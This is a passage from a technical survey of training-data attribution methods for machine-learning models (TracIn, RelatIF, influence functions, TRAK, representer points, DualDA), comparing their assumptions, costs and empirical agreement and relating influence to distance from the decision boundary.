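Influence functions use only the model at the end of training. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up a training example's effects over the course of training. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each of which follows the gradient of one example or a small batch. In the ideal version of TracIn, an example's score is the total fall in the test input's loss over the steps that used that example. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in that loss during training.

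Computing this would mean replaying the training run. For a small step of size $\eta$, however, the fall in the test loss is approximately $\eta$ times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. Engineers routinely save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and TracIn sums the products over $k$ of them:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i).$$

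On a small network for handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues compared the approximate and actual changes at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. The choice of checkpoints matters more than the error in this approximation. Gradients are small late in training, and a single checkpoint from the middle of the run reproduced the full step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did.

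TracIn treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out influence. Under the maximum-margin rule, two copies of A would each be as redundant as B, with a leave-one-out influence of zero. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as a defect of leave-one-out influence, since the copies together matter. A network trained on two copies of a photograph takes gradient steps on both, and TracIn credits each copy with the effect of its own steps. A high TracIn score therefore doesn't imply that removing the example would change anything.

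Many applications restrict TracIn to the last layer, which makes its relation to similarity easy to see. A classifier with several classes has one residual per class, and the last layer's gradient is the product of the list of residuals $r$ and the list of activations $h$. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$(r \cdot r_{\text{test}})\,(h \cdot h_{\text{test}}).$$

At each checkpoint, last-layer TracIn multiplies the similarity between two examples' representations by the similarity between their residuals. The second factor depends on the examples' labels and on how well the model fits them.

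### Keeping outliers off every list

An example with a very large gradient can rank as the most influential for many unrelated test inputs. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) addresses this by limiting an example's global effect. It selects the example that changes the test loss most when reweighting it may move the parameters only a fixed small distance. This is the example with the largest ratio of absolute influence to the size of its effect on the parameters, $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert$. A second version limits the expected change in the model's loss instead. Both versions replace a dot product with a cosine, which depends on the direction of an example's effect but not its size.

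Barshan and colleagues compared influence functions with RelatIF on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. For each of 10,000 test photographs, they took the five training examples that each method rated most helpful. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different photographs in total, and the network gave these an average probability of 0.511. RelatIF returned 26,430 on average, with an average probability of 0.928. RelatIF's examples were also more typical and more specific to each test input.

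RelatIF's top examples also had less effect on the model as a whole. Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 test digits, one at a time, and retrained a logistic regression. The effects on the parameters and the training loss were about ten times smaller for RelatIF's choices than for those of influence functions. RelatIF is designed to do this, but the result doesn't show how much the test predictions depended on either set of examples. On the four-point line, the logistic model has one parameter and can move in only one direction, so RelatIF gives all four points the same score and loses the difference between A and B.

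*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) describes another way to stop noisy labels from dominating. It scores a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes about a test input without them, so an odd label does not in itself raise an example's score.

### What each method needs

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access: to the training procedure, to checkpoints, and to the final model alone. Retraining requires access to the training procedure, and the other methods need less.

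| Method | What it needs from the model | Uses training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | Activations of the final model | No |
| Gradient dot product or cosine | Gradients at the final model | Yes |
| Influence function, RelatIF | Gradients and curvature at the final model | Yes |
| TracIn | Gradients at several checkpoints, and the step sizes | Yes |

Curvature takes the most computation and storage. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing the full Hessian for BERT, an early language model, would take about 12 petabytes. Even an approximation limited to the top five layers took about five minutes per test sentence on a 2015 graphics card. Using only the last layer took less than a hundredth of a second, and similarity took less than a ten-thousandth. For a test set of 1,821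 sentences, the five-layer version would take six days and similarity 0.2 seconds.

Simplifying a gradient method step by step can also produce a score that uses only representations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Concept Influence*, scoring training texts by their influence on a direction in the activations that stands for a trait such as "evil". They first treat the curvature as uniform, and then ignore how parameter changes spread to the activations. Next they replace the loss gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer, and finally they drop the model's own answer. The resulting score is the dot product of a text's activations and the chosen direction. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, and the simplified scores did comparably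 well in many of their filtering tests. But the last step discards information about what the model already does, which the residual provides in logistic regression, so a text can score highly even though training on it would change little.

An outsider may not have access to a model's internals. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained substitute models on the same data and computed gradients on those. The substitutes approximated the original well if they belonged to the same architecture family, even at a different size, and poorly otherwise. Gradients from untrained networks also gave informative scores. This is convenient, but it suggests that gradient scores depend partly on the data and the architecture, independently of what the model has learned.

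### Whether the rankings agree

Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT classifiers to judge whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. For 100 test inputs, they ranked 500 training examples by each method and compared the rankings. Influence functions agreed closely with plain gradient dot products, and RelatIF with gradient cosines, so leaving out the curvature hardly changed the order. Rankings by similarity of representations correlated only modestly with any of the gradient rankings.

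In their language models, Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings. In a more lenient test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two random training examples another method ranks higher. Between gradient methods and methods of any other kind, accuracy never exceeded 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even this may overstate the agreement, because they fitted a separate predictor for each test input. A fitted predictor can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would predict each other perfectly.

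Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the top-ranked training examples and retrained the model. Similarity did about as well as the gradient methods in this test, even though their rankings had little in common. This is possible if each list contains different examples that affect the prediction.

Another of their tests suggests that correcting for vector length sometimes matters more than the choice between representations and gradients. The sentence-pair classifier tended to conclude that one sentence followed from another merely because the two shared words. For test pairs on which it made this mistake, the researchers measured word overlap in the top-ranked training pairs. Randomly chosen pairs had an overlap rate of 0.40. Among the scores that correct for vector length, cosine similarity of representations reached 0.56, and RelatIF and gradient cosine similarity both reached 0.55. Scores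 based on unadjusted dot products, whether of representations or gradients, reached only 0.43 or 0.44.

### Whether the examples look right

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, had reached a similar conclusion with image, text and table data, using logistic regression and neural networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. One test checked whether the top-ranked training example had the class that the model predicted for the test input. For another, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test input. These are the average success rates:

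| What the method compares | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, by distance | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, by cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers, by cosine | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradients, by dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients, by cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |

Influence functions and gradient dot products failed because a few training images with very large gradients ranked highest for many test images, whatever their class. The same problem motivated RelatIF.

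Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosines, but much of the near-perfect score of 0.996 in the same-class test comes from the labels. They show that for logistic regression, the gradient cosine is the cosine of the residuals multiplied by the cosine of the inputs. With two classes, the cosine of the residuals is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. Similarity of representations does not use the labels. In the merged-class test, where residuals alone did no better than chance, gradient cosines scored 0.753 and the cosine of all hidden layers 0.738. A weakness of the all-layer comparison is that on some datasets its rankings barely changed when the researchers replaced the trained network with one with random parameters.

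The most influential training example does not always belong to the same class as the test point. In the logistic model, C ties for the highest influence on the test point at 2.5, but it would fail the same-class test. Hanawa and colleagues designed both class tests to measure whether an explanation seems plausible to a user, so a low score does not prove that a method estimates influence badly.

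The residuals may mislead in another way when the output is text. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), gradient similarity in language models depends more on the format of the answer than on the content of the task. A gradient-based search can then favour training examples whose answers match the test answer only in format.

### Finding wrong labels

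Many comparisons test how well each method finds training labels that the researchers have deliberately corrupted. The researchers rank examples by self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. Pruthi and colleagues did this with 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and one other method.

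Newer results conflict. *f-INE* (2025) found that TracIn performed about as well on the same photographs as the paper's own method, which beat influence functions by 14% on average. In *Integrated Influence* (2025), all the methods scored about the same on CIFAR-10 and on a set of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images from each.

Even if one method were consistently best at finding wrong labels, that would show little about how well it traces predictions. In logistic regression, self-influence on the loss contains the square of the residual, so any method that includes the residual will tend to rank wrong labels near the top. Similarity can't be tested this way, because every example is at distance zero from itself, whether its label is right or wrong.

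### Whether the estimates agree with retraining

The influence function is accurate for models that satisfy its assumptions. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on images of the ten handwritten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. They ran a similar check on a small neural network with 100 images, but continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

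That difference matters in deep networks, where, as Zhu and Cangelosi note, estimates may not match the results of full retraining. Wei and colleagues argue that gradient methods are better suited to predicting how a finished model would change if it were trained a little further without a given example. In their tests on tables, images and text, gradient dot products sometimes predicted this change well at first, but became less accurate as the further training went on. Influence functions, which also account for curvature, were steadier but never as accurate as the dot products at their best.

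Gradient methods also have a mixed record in recent tests on image classifiers. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) compares several estimators with leave-one-out retraining on photographs in 100 classes, and its own estimator performed best. But the experiment used only the 30 examples each method ranked highest, so it couldn't detect influential examples that a method had missed.

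A common alternative is to retrain on many random subsets of the data. Researchers add up the scores of the examples in each subset and check whether the sums rank the retrained models' outputs correctly, which assumes additivity. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies this test to four gradient-based and related methods, with 100 retrained networks. The results varied so much with the random seed that the researchers doubted either the test or the ability of influence functions to capture the effect of individual examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test uses newly trained models, so it can't establish whether an attribution is right for one particular model. Neither of these two retraining experiments lists similarity of representations among its methods, so they can't settle whether gradients do better.

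*TRAK* (2023) introduced a gradient method that needs less computation. It replaces the network with a model that is linear in the parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection and applies a leave-one-out formula to the result. On CIFAR-10, its scores correlated with scores from extensive retraining, while those of the other methods compared, including TracIn and influence functions, did not.

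Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, explain how such a method can succeed while ranking examples in the wrong exact order. Under their assumptions, which include fewer parameters than training examples, an example has far more influence on an exact copy of itself than on an unrelated input. In both cases, the error from the linear replacement can be as large as the influence itself. That is enough to change the order of examples with similar influence, but strong influences can still be distinguished from weak ones. A search by similarity would also distinguish an exact copy from an unrelated input, so the harder test for gradient methods is to rank the examples in between.

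## Why examples near the decision boundary tend to be influential

On the four-point line, A and C are the training points closest to the boundary, and they had the most influence under both the maximum-margin rule and logistic regression. A short argument suggests that this should happen more generally:

1. Other things being equal, an example's influence grows with its residual.
2. Correctly classified examples far from the boundary have small residuals.
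3. Influential examples therefore lie mostly near the boundary.

The first premise comes from the influence function, which multiplies the residual by a curvature-adjusted similarity. The second comes from the shape of common loss functions. In logistic regression, for example, the size of the residual falls from 0.5 on the boundary to 0.007 for a correctly classified example with a score of 5.

This argument assumes that other things are equal, but examples further from the boundary often have more leverage. In the logistic model with one weight, influence is proportional to the residual times the distance from the boundary at zero. That product peaks at 0.28 about 1.3 units out, then falls to 0.14 at 3 units and 0.03 at 5. It is zero on the boundary because the model has no constant term, so its threshold is fixed. Influence eventually fades with distance, but the closest example need not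 be the most influential.

Examples near the boundary also help fix its position. According to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), each example in logistic regression adds to a matrix that reflects how firmly the data determine the weights. The size of its contribution depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 on the boundary and only 0.045 at a score of 3, so even many distant examples can leave the boundary's position uncertain. The factor is small far from the boundary on either side, even where the residual is large. A badly misclassified example therefore has a strong effect on the weights but does little to limit how far other examples can move them.

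### Support vectors

In a support vector machine, the family of methods that includes the maximum-margin classifier, distant examples have no influence in any number of dimensions, just as B and D have none on the four-point line. Burges explains in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (1998) that retraining on only the support vectors, which score +1 or −1, would produce the same boundary. Moving the other examples would not change the boundary either, as long as their scores didn't cross those two values.

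Examples near the boundary tend to be influential because of their residuals. When the classes overlap, the usual version of the method penalises each example by the amount its score falls short of 1 on the correct side. Beyond 1 the penalty is flat at zero, so the residual is zero. For leave-one-out influence, *LOSDD* (2022), a paper on detecting outliers, states that if an example has zero weight in the solution, removing it leaves the solution optimal for the other examples.

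This also limits the classifier's error rate. Leaving out an example that isn't a support vector doesn't change the classifier, which still gets that example right, so leave-one-out errors can occur only on support vectors. Cortes and Vapnik state that if the classifier separates the training data without error, its expected error rate on new data is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples.

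### Cui's theorem

Most losses never become completely flat, so the interesting question is how influence is spread across a whole training set. Cui (2026) answers this in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* for linear models with about as many features as training examples. In these models, an example's influence depends on all the other examples as well as on the example itself, whereas in the older theory, where the number of features is fixed while the number of examples grows, it comes to depend on that example alone.

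In Cui's setting there are $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and every feature is an independent standard Gaussian number. A hidden vector $\beta$ of length 1 determines the labels without noise. With two classes, the label of $x$ is the sign of $\beta^\top x$. Training finds the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the average of a convex loss plus the penalty $(\lambda/2)\lVert w\rVert^2$. The influence of example $i$ is the squared change in the weights after its removal, multiplied by $n$:

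$$\mathrm{DFBETA}_i = n\,\lVert \hat w - \hat w_{(i)}\rVert^2.$$

Cui proves that as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio, the distribution of these influences across the training set settles down to a fixed one. The formula for it is

$$\varphi(g_1, g_2) = V_2\left(\frac{r - g_1}{V_1}\right)^2, \qquad r = \arg\min_z \left[\ell(z, g_2) + \frac{(z-g_1)^2}{2V_1}\right].$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are correlated Gaussian variables. The first represents the score an example gets from a model trained without it, and the second represents its true score $\beta^\top x$. Adding the example to the training set moves its score from $g_1$ to $r$, which balances lowering the example's loss against staying near $g_1$. At the minimum, $(r-g_1)/V_1$ equals the residual with its sign reversed, so the influence is the squared residual times $V_2$.

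The constants $V_1$ and $V_2$ depend on the curvature of the loss and are the same for every example. Leverage therefore doesn't differ between examples, which makes this setting unusually favourable to the residual argument. Gaussian points in many dimensions all have nearly the same length, and very little of that length lies along any one direction, including the direction that crosses the boundary.

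Setting $V_1 = 1$ for illustration, the logistic loss gives these values:

| Score towards the correct label, trained without the example | Score after adding it | Size of residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 0.23 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.161 |
| −1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.359 |
| −3 | −2.11 | 0.89 | 0.795 |

Influence keeps rising on the wrong side of the boundary, where an example at a distance of 3 has about five times the influence of one on the boundary. At any given distance, most examples are correctly classified and have low influence, while a few are misclassified and have high influence. The gap between the two groups widens with distance, but Cui finds that *average* influence still falls, because a reasonably good model makes few mistakes far from its boundary.

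The decline in average influence therefore depends on how quickly errors become rarer with distance from the boundary. With the values in the table, average influence is lower at a distance of 3 than on the boundary only if fewer than about 20% of the examples at that distance are on the wrong side. It would be no lower if a fifth of all labels were wrong at random. Cui's proof covers noiseless labels, and the extension to noisy ones is a conjecture.

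The simulations used logistic regression with twice as many examples as features and $\lambda = 0.05$. With 4,000 features, the measured influences closely followed the predicted distribution, with many low values and a thin tail of high ones. A second simulation, with 3,000 features, grouped examples whose scores were within 0.02 of a chosen value, and average influence fell with distance from the decision boundary as predicted. The second result is important support because Cui derives the relationship with distance by a heuristic argument, and the proof covers only the distribution of influence across the whole training set.

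Cui also tried two real tasks, telling odd from even handwritten MNIST digits and diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. For each task, Cui trained a small neural network on one part of the data to produce features, then fitted two logistic regressions. The first, fitted to a second, large part of the data (50,000 digits or 3,000 X-rays), stood in for the true rule $\beta$. The other, fitted to just 500 examples, was the model under study. Cui then constructed artificial points in the plane containing the two weight vectors, labelled them with the stand-in for the true rule, and added them to the 500 examples one at a time. After each addition, Cui refitted the model and measured its error on test data.

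The resulting maps looked broadly like the one for Gaussian data. But the experiment added points instead of removing them, and the points were lists of features that may not correspond to any real image. It also retrained only the final linear layer. It therefore tests the geometry of linear classifiers with learned features, but not whether the pattern holds when the whole network is retrained.

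### Wrong labels

A mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary is the clearest exception to the idea that influential examples lie close to it. Suppose we add a fifth point, E, at +5 to the logistic model on the line, keeping the penalty and the other points' weights unchanged. If E is labelled positive, the score at 2.5 rises only from 2.5 to 2.54. If E is mislabelled as negative, the score falls to 0.32, and E becomes the most influential point in the training set.

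After training with the wrong label, E's own score is 0.63, compared with 5 under the model trained without it. E has pulled the weight down so far that E itself now looks borderline. Measuring distance with the finished model can therefore mislead, because an outlier's own influence can place it near the boundary. Cui avoids this by using the score from a model trained without the example. *LOSDD* notes that outliers are often support vectors themselves, and it also scores them using a model trained without them.

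Some losses limit how much a mislabelled example can affect the model. A logistic residual can't exceed 1, however wrong the label, whereas a least-squares residual has no upper limit. The support vector machine for overlapping classes caps each example's weight at $C$, which Burges compares to limiting how hard any one point can push on the boundary.

### Isolated examples

Even a correctly labelled example can be influential if it is isolated and the model would misclassify it without training on it. A flexible network can fit such an example by bending the boundary around it. The trained model may then classify the example with a large margin, so the margin doesn't show how much the prediction depended on that one example.

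*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) provides some evidence from real images. A photograph's memorisation score is how much the chance of classifying it correctly drops when it is left out of training. Feldman and Zhang had published these scores for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. They estimated the scores by training 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the photographs. Torkamani and colleagues trained one network of the same type until it fitted every training photograph, then checked how well its margins predicted the scores.

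The rank correlation between margin and memorisation was −0.655, so photographs with small margins tended to be the memorised ones. But the margin identified only 18 of the 500 most memorised photographs, where chance would give about five. A score based on neighbourhoods did better, with a correlation of −0.763 and 88 of the 500 identified at its best setting. It uses distances between the network's output scores to measure how well other examples of the same class surround a photograph, compared with the training data as a whole. It gives dense clusters less weight than simple counting would.

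Torkamani and colleagues report five settings, and the best one looks best partly because they judged all five against the same memorisation scores. But with even the worst setting they found 50, far more than with the margin. Memorisation is also an example's influence on its own prediction, so an isolated photograph can score highly and have no effect on any test image that doesn't resemble it.

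### Crowded stretches of boundary

The opposite problem arises when many similar examples lie near the same stretch of boundary. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) conjectures that one image from a group of similar images in the same class may be enough to determine the boundary near them. Two copies of A on the four-point line form such a group. Under the maximum-margin rule, removing one would leave the score at 2.5 unchanged, but removing both would lower it by 1.75.

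Logistic regression reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With ten copies of A, removing one copy lowers the score at 2.5 by 0.16, less than half the effect of removing A when there is only one. Removing all ten lowers it by 2.46. Each copy still has a sizeable residual, but the copies also make the model's parameters harder to move in the direction they push them. The residual alone therefore overstates the effect of removing one copy, and adding up the separate effects would understate the effect of removing all ten.

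Cui's Gaussian data contain no such crowds. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) cites a result that random vectors in many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so each example's direction overlaps little with the others'. Real training sets contain near-duplicates, so distance from the boundary is probably a poorer guide to leave-one-out influence in them than in Cui's simulations.

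### The whole model or one prediction

Cui measures an example's effect on all the weights together, but training-data attribution concerns a single prediction. In a linear model, the change in a test input's score is the dot product of that input with the change in the weights, so even a large change in the weights that is perpendicular to the input leaves the score the same. A training example's residual is the same for every test input, so ranking examples by residual, or by distance from the boundary, would give the same list for every prediction.

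Barshan and colleagues found that influence functions kept returning the same training examples in a logistic regression on handwritten digits, as they did on CIFAR-10. Across 10,000 test digits, only 2,704 different training digits ranked first, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.168. Most of these digits were therefore well on the wrong side of the boundary rather than near it.

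In their retraining experiment, removing the top-rated digit changed the loss on the test digit by an average of 0.0106 for influence functions, about 0.0085 for RelatIF and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. Discounting global effects, as RelatIF does, reduced the average change only a little, while selecting by similarity alone roughly halved it. Each average has a standard error of about 0.0025, so the gap between influence functions and RelatIF could easily be chance, and even the larger gap to the nearest neighbour is uncertain.

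Whether it helps to look only at nearby examples depends on how flexible the model is. Burges compares the boundary of a linear support vector machine to a stiff sheet with support vectors pushing on it from both sides. A push at one end tilts the whole sheet, so an example far along the boundary can change a prediction at the other end. A more flexible machine can compare inputs with a function such as $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is almost zero for inputs far apart, so a distant support vector contributes almost nothing directly to the score. Changes to the boundary of such a model stay mostly local, so it makes sense to search near the test input.

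### Finding the relevant stretch

For a flexible model, a local method has to find the part of the boundary that matters for the test input. The simplest way is bisection, which needs only the model's predictions:

1. Pair the test input with an input that the model puts in the other class.
2. Classify the point halfway between them.
3. Keep the half of the line whose ends fall in different classes.
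4. Repeat until the remaining segment is short enough.

In the one-input network from earlier, with the score $\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-2) - 0.5$, the search can reach different boundary points from a test input at 1.9, depending on which input it is paired with. Pairing it with 0, which has a negative score, gives midpoints of 0.95 (positive) and then 0.475 (negative), and the search converges to the boundary point at 0.5. Pairing it with 5 leads to the boundary point at 3.5. These points are at similar distances from the test input, 1.4 and 1.6, but different training examples may determine their positions. The choice of partner can therefore affect which examples a local method finds.

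Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, deal with this by trying many pairs. They want to find the smallest change to a person's data that would change a prediction, such as a diagnosis of heart disease. They draw random pairs of correctly classified training examples from opposite classes, use bisection to find where the line between each pair crosses the boundary, and keep the crossing point closest to the person's data. On four datasets, their method found changes 5% to 50% smaller than those from existing tools. It can still miss a closer part of the boundary if none of the sampled lines cross it.

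After finding a boundary point, one could search for the training examples near it. On the four-point line, bisecting between 2.5 and C leads to the boundary at 0. The nearest training points are A and C, which is the right answer under both fitting rules. The search is harder with photographs because the boundary point is a blend of two pictures and may not resemble any training example. Burfitt and colleagues also point out that distances between points in many dimensions tend to be similar. The search would probably have to use the network's representations instead of pixels.

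Recent measurements suggest that an image may be close to the decision boundary in many directions, not just one. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also used bisection to find the boundary along random directions between these. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary was close to the image across a large space of possible changes.

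For an ordinarily trained network, these changes were still hard to see at the 50th direction. The nearest boundary therefore separates a photograph from a nearly identical picture that the network misclassifies, rather than from a real photograph of something else. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was also more curved there than between two real test images. Bisecting between photographs can therefore lead to a differently shaped part of the boundary than searching for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Training the network to resist such small changes moved the boundary further away and flattened it. The training method mattered far more than the network's architecture or accuracy.

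Burfitt and colleagues found a similar difference between regions when they measured how much boundary a network has. They used ten rounds of bisection to find 10,000 boundary points between training images of opposite classes, then estimated the amount of boundary in small boxes around these points and around the training images themselves. In convolutional image networks, they varied dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. More dropout generally increased the amount of boundary between the classes. Around the training images, the amount first fell, and it was lowest at or just below the dropout setting with the best test accuracy.

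These measurements describe finished networks and don't identify the training examples responsible for any part of the boundary. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) came closer to doing so by moving training images slightly and measuring how the boundaries of the resulting networks changed. The boundaries were extremely sensitive to these shifts, and a shift in one direction could suddenly make a network insensitive to changes in perpendicular directions. A search confined to a training example's immediate surroundings may therefore miss parts of the boundary that the example affects.

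## Stand-in models that divide a prediction among training examples

Several methods fit a stand-in model, a simpler model that imitates the network and whose score is a sum with one term per training example. An example's term, called its credit here, is large only if the example has a large weight in the stand-in and its representation is similar to the test input's. These methods combine ranking examples by distance from the boundary, which alone gives the same list for every prediction, with ranking them by closeness to the test input, which alone ignores how much each example matters to the boundary.

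### One term per training example

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the last layer of an ordinary network can supply such a sum. Suppose the last layer computes the score $s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the final representation of the input $x$. Training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples plus an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the weights:

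$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(s(x_i)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Where training has settled, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i'(s(x_i))\,h(x_i) + \lambda w = 0.$$

Solving for $w$ turns the weights into a sum over training examples, and multiplying by the test input's representation does the same for the score:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i h(x_i), \qquad s(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\, h(x_i)\cdot h(x_{\text{test}}), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{L_i'(s(x_i))}{\lambda n}.$$

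This is the representer theorem of Yeh and colleagues, apart from a factor of two in how they write the penalty. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the negative of the example's residual, divided by $\lambda n$. The derivation needs a zero gradient only in the last layer, so the network doesn't have to be at a global minimum and can have any number of earlier layers. With several classes, each class has its own set of weights.

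The logistic model on the four-point line has $\lambda \approx 0.206$ and the score $x$. By the theorem, A and C each contribute 0.82 to the score at the test point 2.5, and B and D each contribute 0.43, for a total of 2.5.

These credits are about two and a half times the influence function's estimates of 0.33 and 0.18. Both formulas multiply a residual by a similarity, but the influence function divides by the curvature of the whole objective, 0.507 here, and the theorem divides by the curvature of the penalty alone, 0.206. With only one weight, this changes every credit by the same factor, but with more weights it can change the order and even the sign. For example, the two-pixel images (4, 1) and (1, 4) from earlier have a dot product of 8, so the training image supports the test image's label under the theorem, but is harmful under the influence function.

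Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive credit excitatory and those with negative credit inhibitory. They studied a network that classifies animal photographs and that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each of these four images showed an antelope with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and had the other animal's label.

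This is a plausible source of the error and a useful lead for someone cleaning the data, but Yeh and colleagues didn't test it by correcting the four labels and retraining. An example's weight for a class is also the same for every test input, so four images with large weights could easily recur across 12 similar photographs. Evidence against "antelope" also doesn't by itself explain why the network chose "deer".

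### Starting from a trained network

Many networks have no such penalty on the last layer, or stopped training before the gradient reached zero. Adding the penalty and retraining would produce a different network, which might behave differently, so Yeh and colleagues argue that its credits couldn't explain the original. They refit the last layer to imitate the original network instead:

1. Run every training example through the network, and record its final representation and the probabilities the network gives to each class.
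2. Keep the earlier layers fixed, and start a new last layer from the network's own weights.
3. Adjust the new layer to reproduce the recorded probabilities, with an L2 penalty.
4. Continue until the gradient is almost exactly zero, because the division is exact only there.
5. Calculate each example's weight from its residual in the new fit, and multiply it by the example's similarity to the test input.

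The recorded probabilities replace the training labels, so the residual is now the gap between the network's output and the stand-in's output. For example, a training photograph of a wolf may be labelled "dog" even though the network confidently classifies it as a wolf. The penalty usually makes the stand-in less confident than the network, so the photograph will tend to get a positive weight for "wolf", even though its label pushed the network away from "wolf" during the original training.

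Yeh and colleagues checked the procedure on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The probabilities calculated from the sum correlated almost perfectly with the network's actual probabilities, for both training and test images, and the procedure took less than a minute. However, most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so even two models that only agreed on the class would correlate strongly. The check therefore provides little evidence about borderline images.

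Stand-in models can also assign credits for test inputs where influence functions give zero or nearly zero. For more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero. For roughly 200 more, the largest influence was between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-28}$, small enough to cause numerical trouble. In a two-dimensional example with widely separated classes, influence functions gave zero for every training point, while the stand-in model gave the largest credits to points near the boundary on both sides.

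The zeros arise partly because Yeh and colleagues measured influence on the test loss, which is nearly flat when the network is confident. Measuring influence on the score instead would remove that cause. Another cause is that training residuals can become tiny when the classes are far apart. The penalty prevents this in the stand-in, because its weights are a sum of residuals times representations and would be zero if every residual were zero.

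A test with wrong labels used CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and horses. With 40% of the labels flipped, a logistic regression trained on them reached an accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated inspector then checked the photographs with the largest weights first, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the model. This method found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did and led to higher accuracy. Both methods did better than checking at random. But ranking by weight uses only the residual, so the result doesn't test the similarity term. The logistic regression also learned from the labels directly rather than imitating a trained network.

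### A support vector machine as the last layer

The representer theorem gives some credit to almost every training example, because logistic residuals never reach zero. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, which gives zero weight to examples beyond the margin. Its first part, DualDA, assigns credits to training examples, and its second, XDA, traces those credits back to pixels.

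DualDA keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits one weight vector per class to the training labels. For each training example, the score for the correct class should exceed the score for every other class by at least 1. The penalty for a shortfall is its size multiplied by a constant $C$. The solution is again a weighted sum of training representations. An example has a positive or zero weight for its own class and a negative or zero weight for every other class. High values of $C$ concentrate the weight on fewer examples than low values do.

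DualDA doesn't fit its stand-in to the network's outputs, so the stand-in may not resemble the network. Yolcu and colleagues cite theoretical results that gradient descent tends towards large margins, and note that networks can behave like support vector machines under certain conditions. They also compared stand-ins with the original networks by the directions of their last-layer weights and output scores, and by their predicted classes. Similarity was high overall and comparable to that of representer points.

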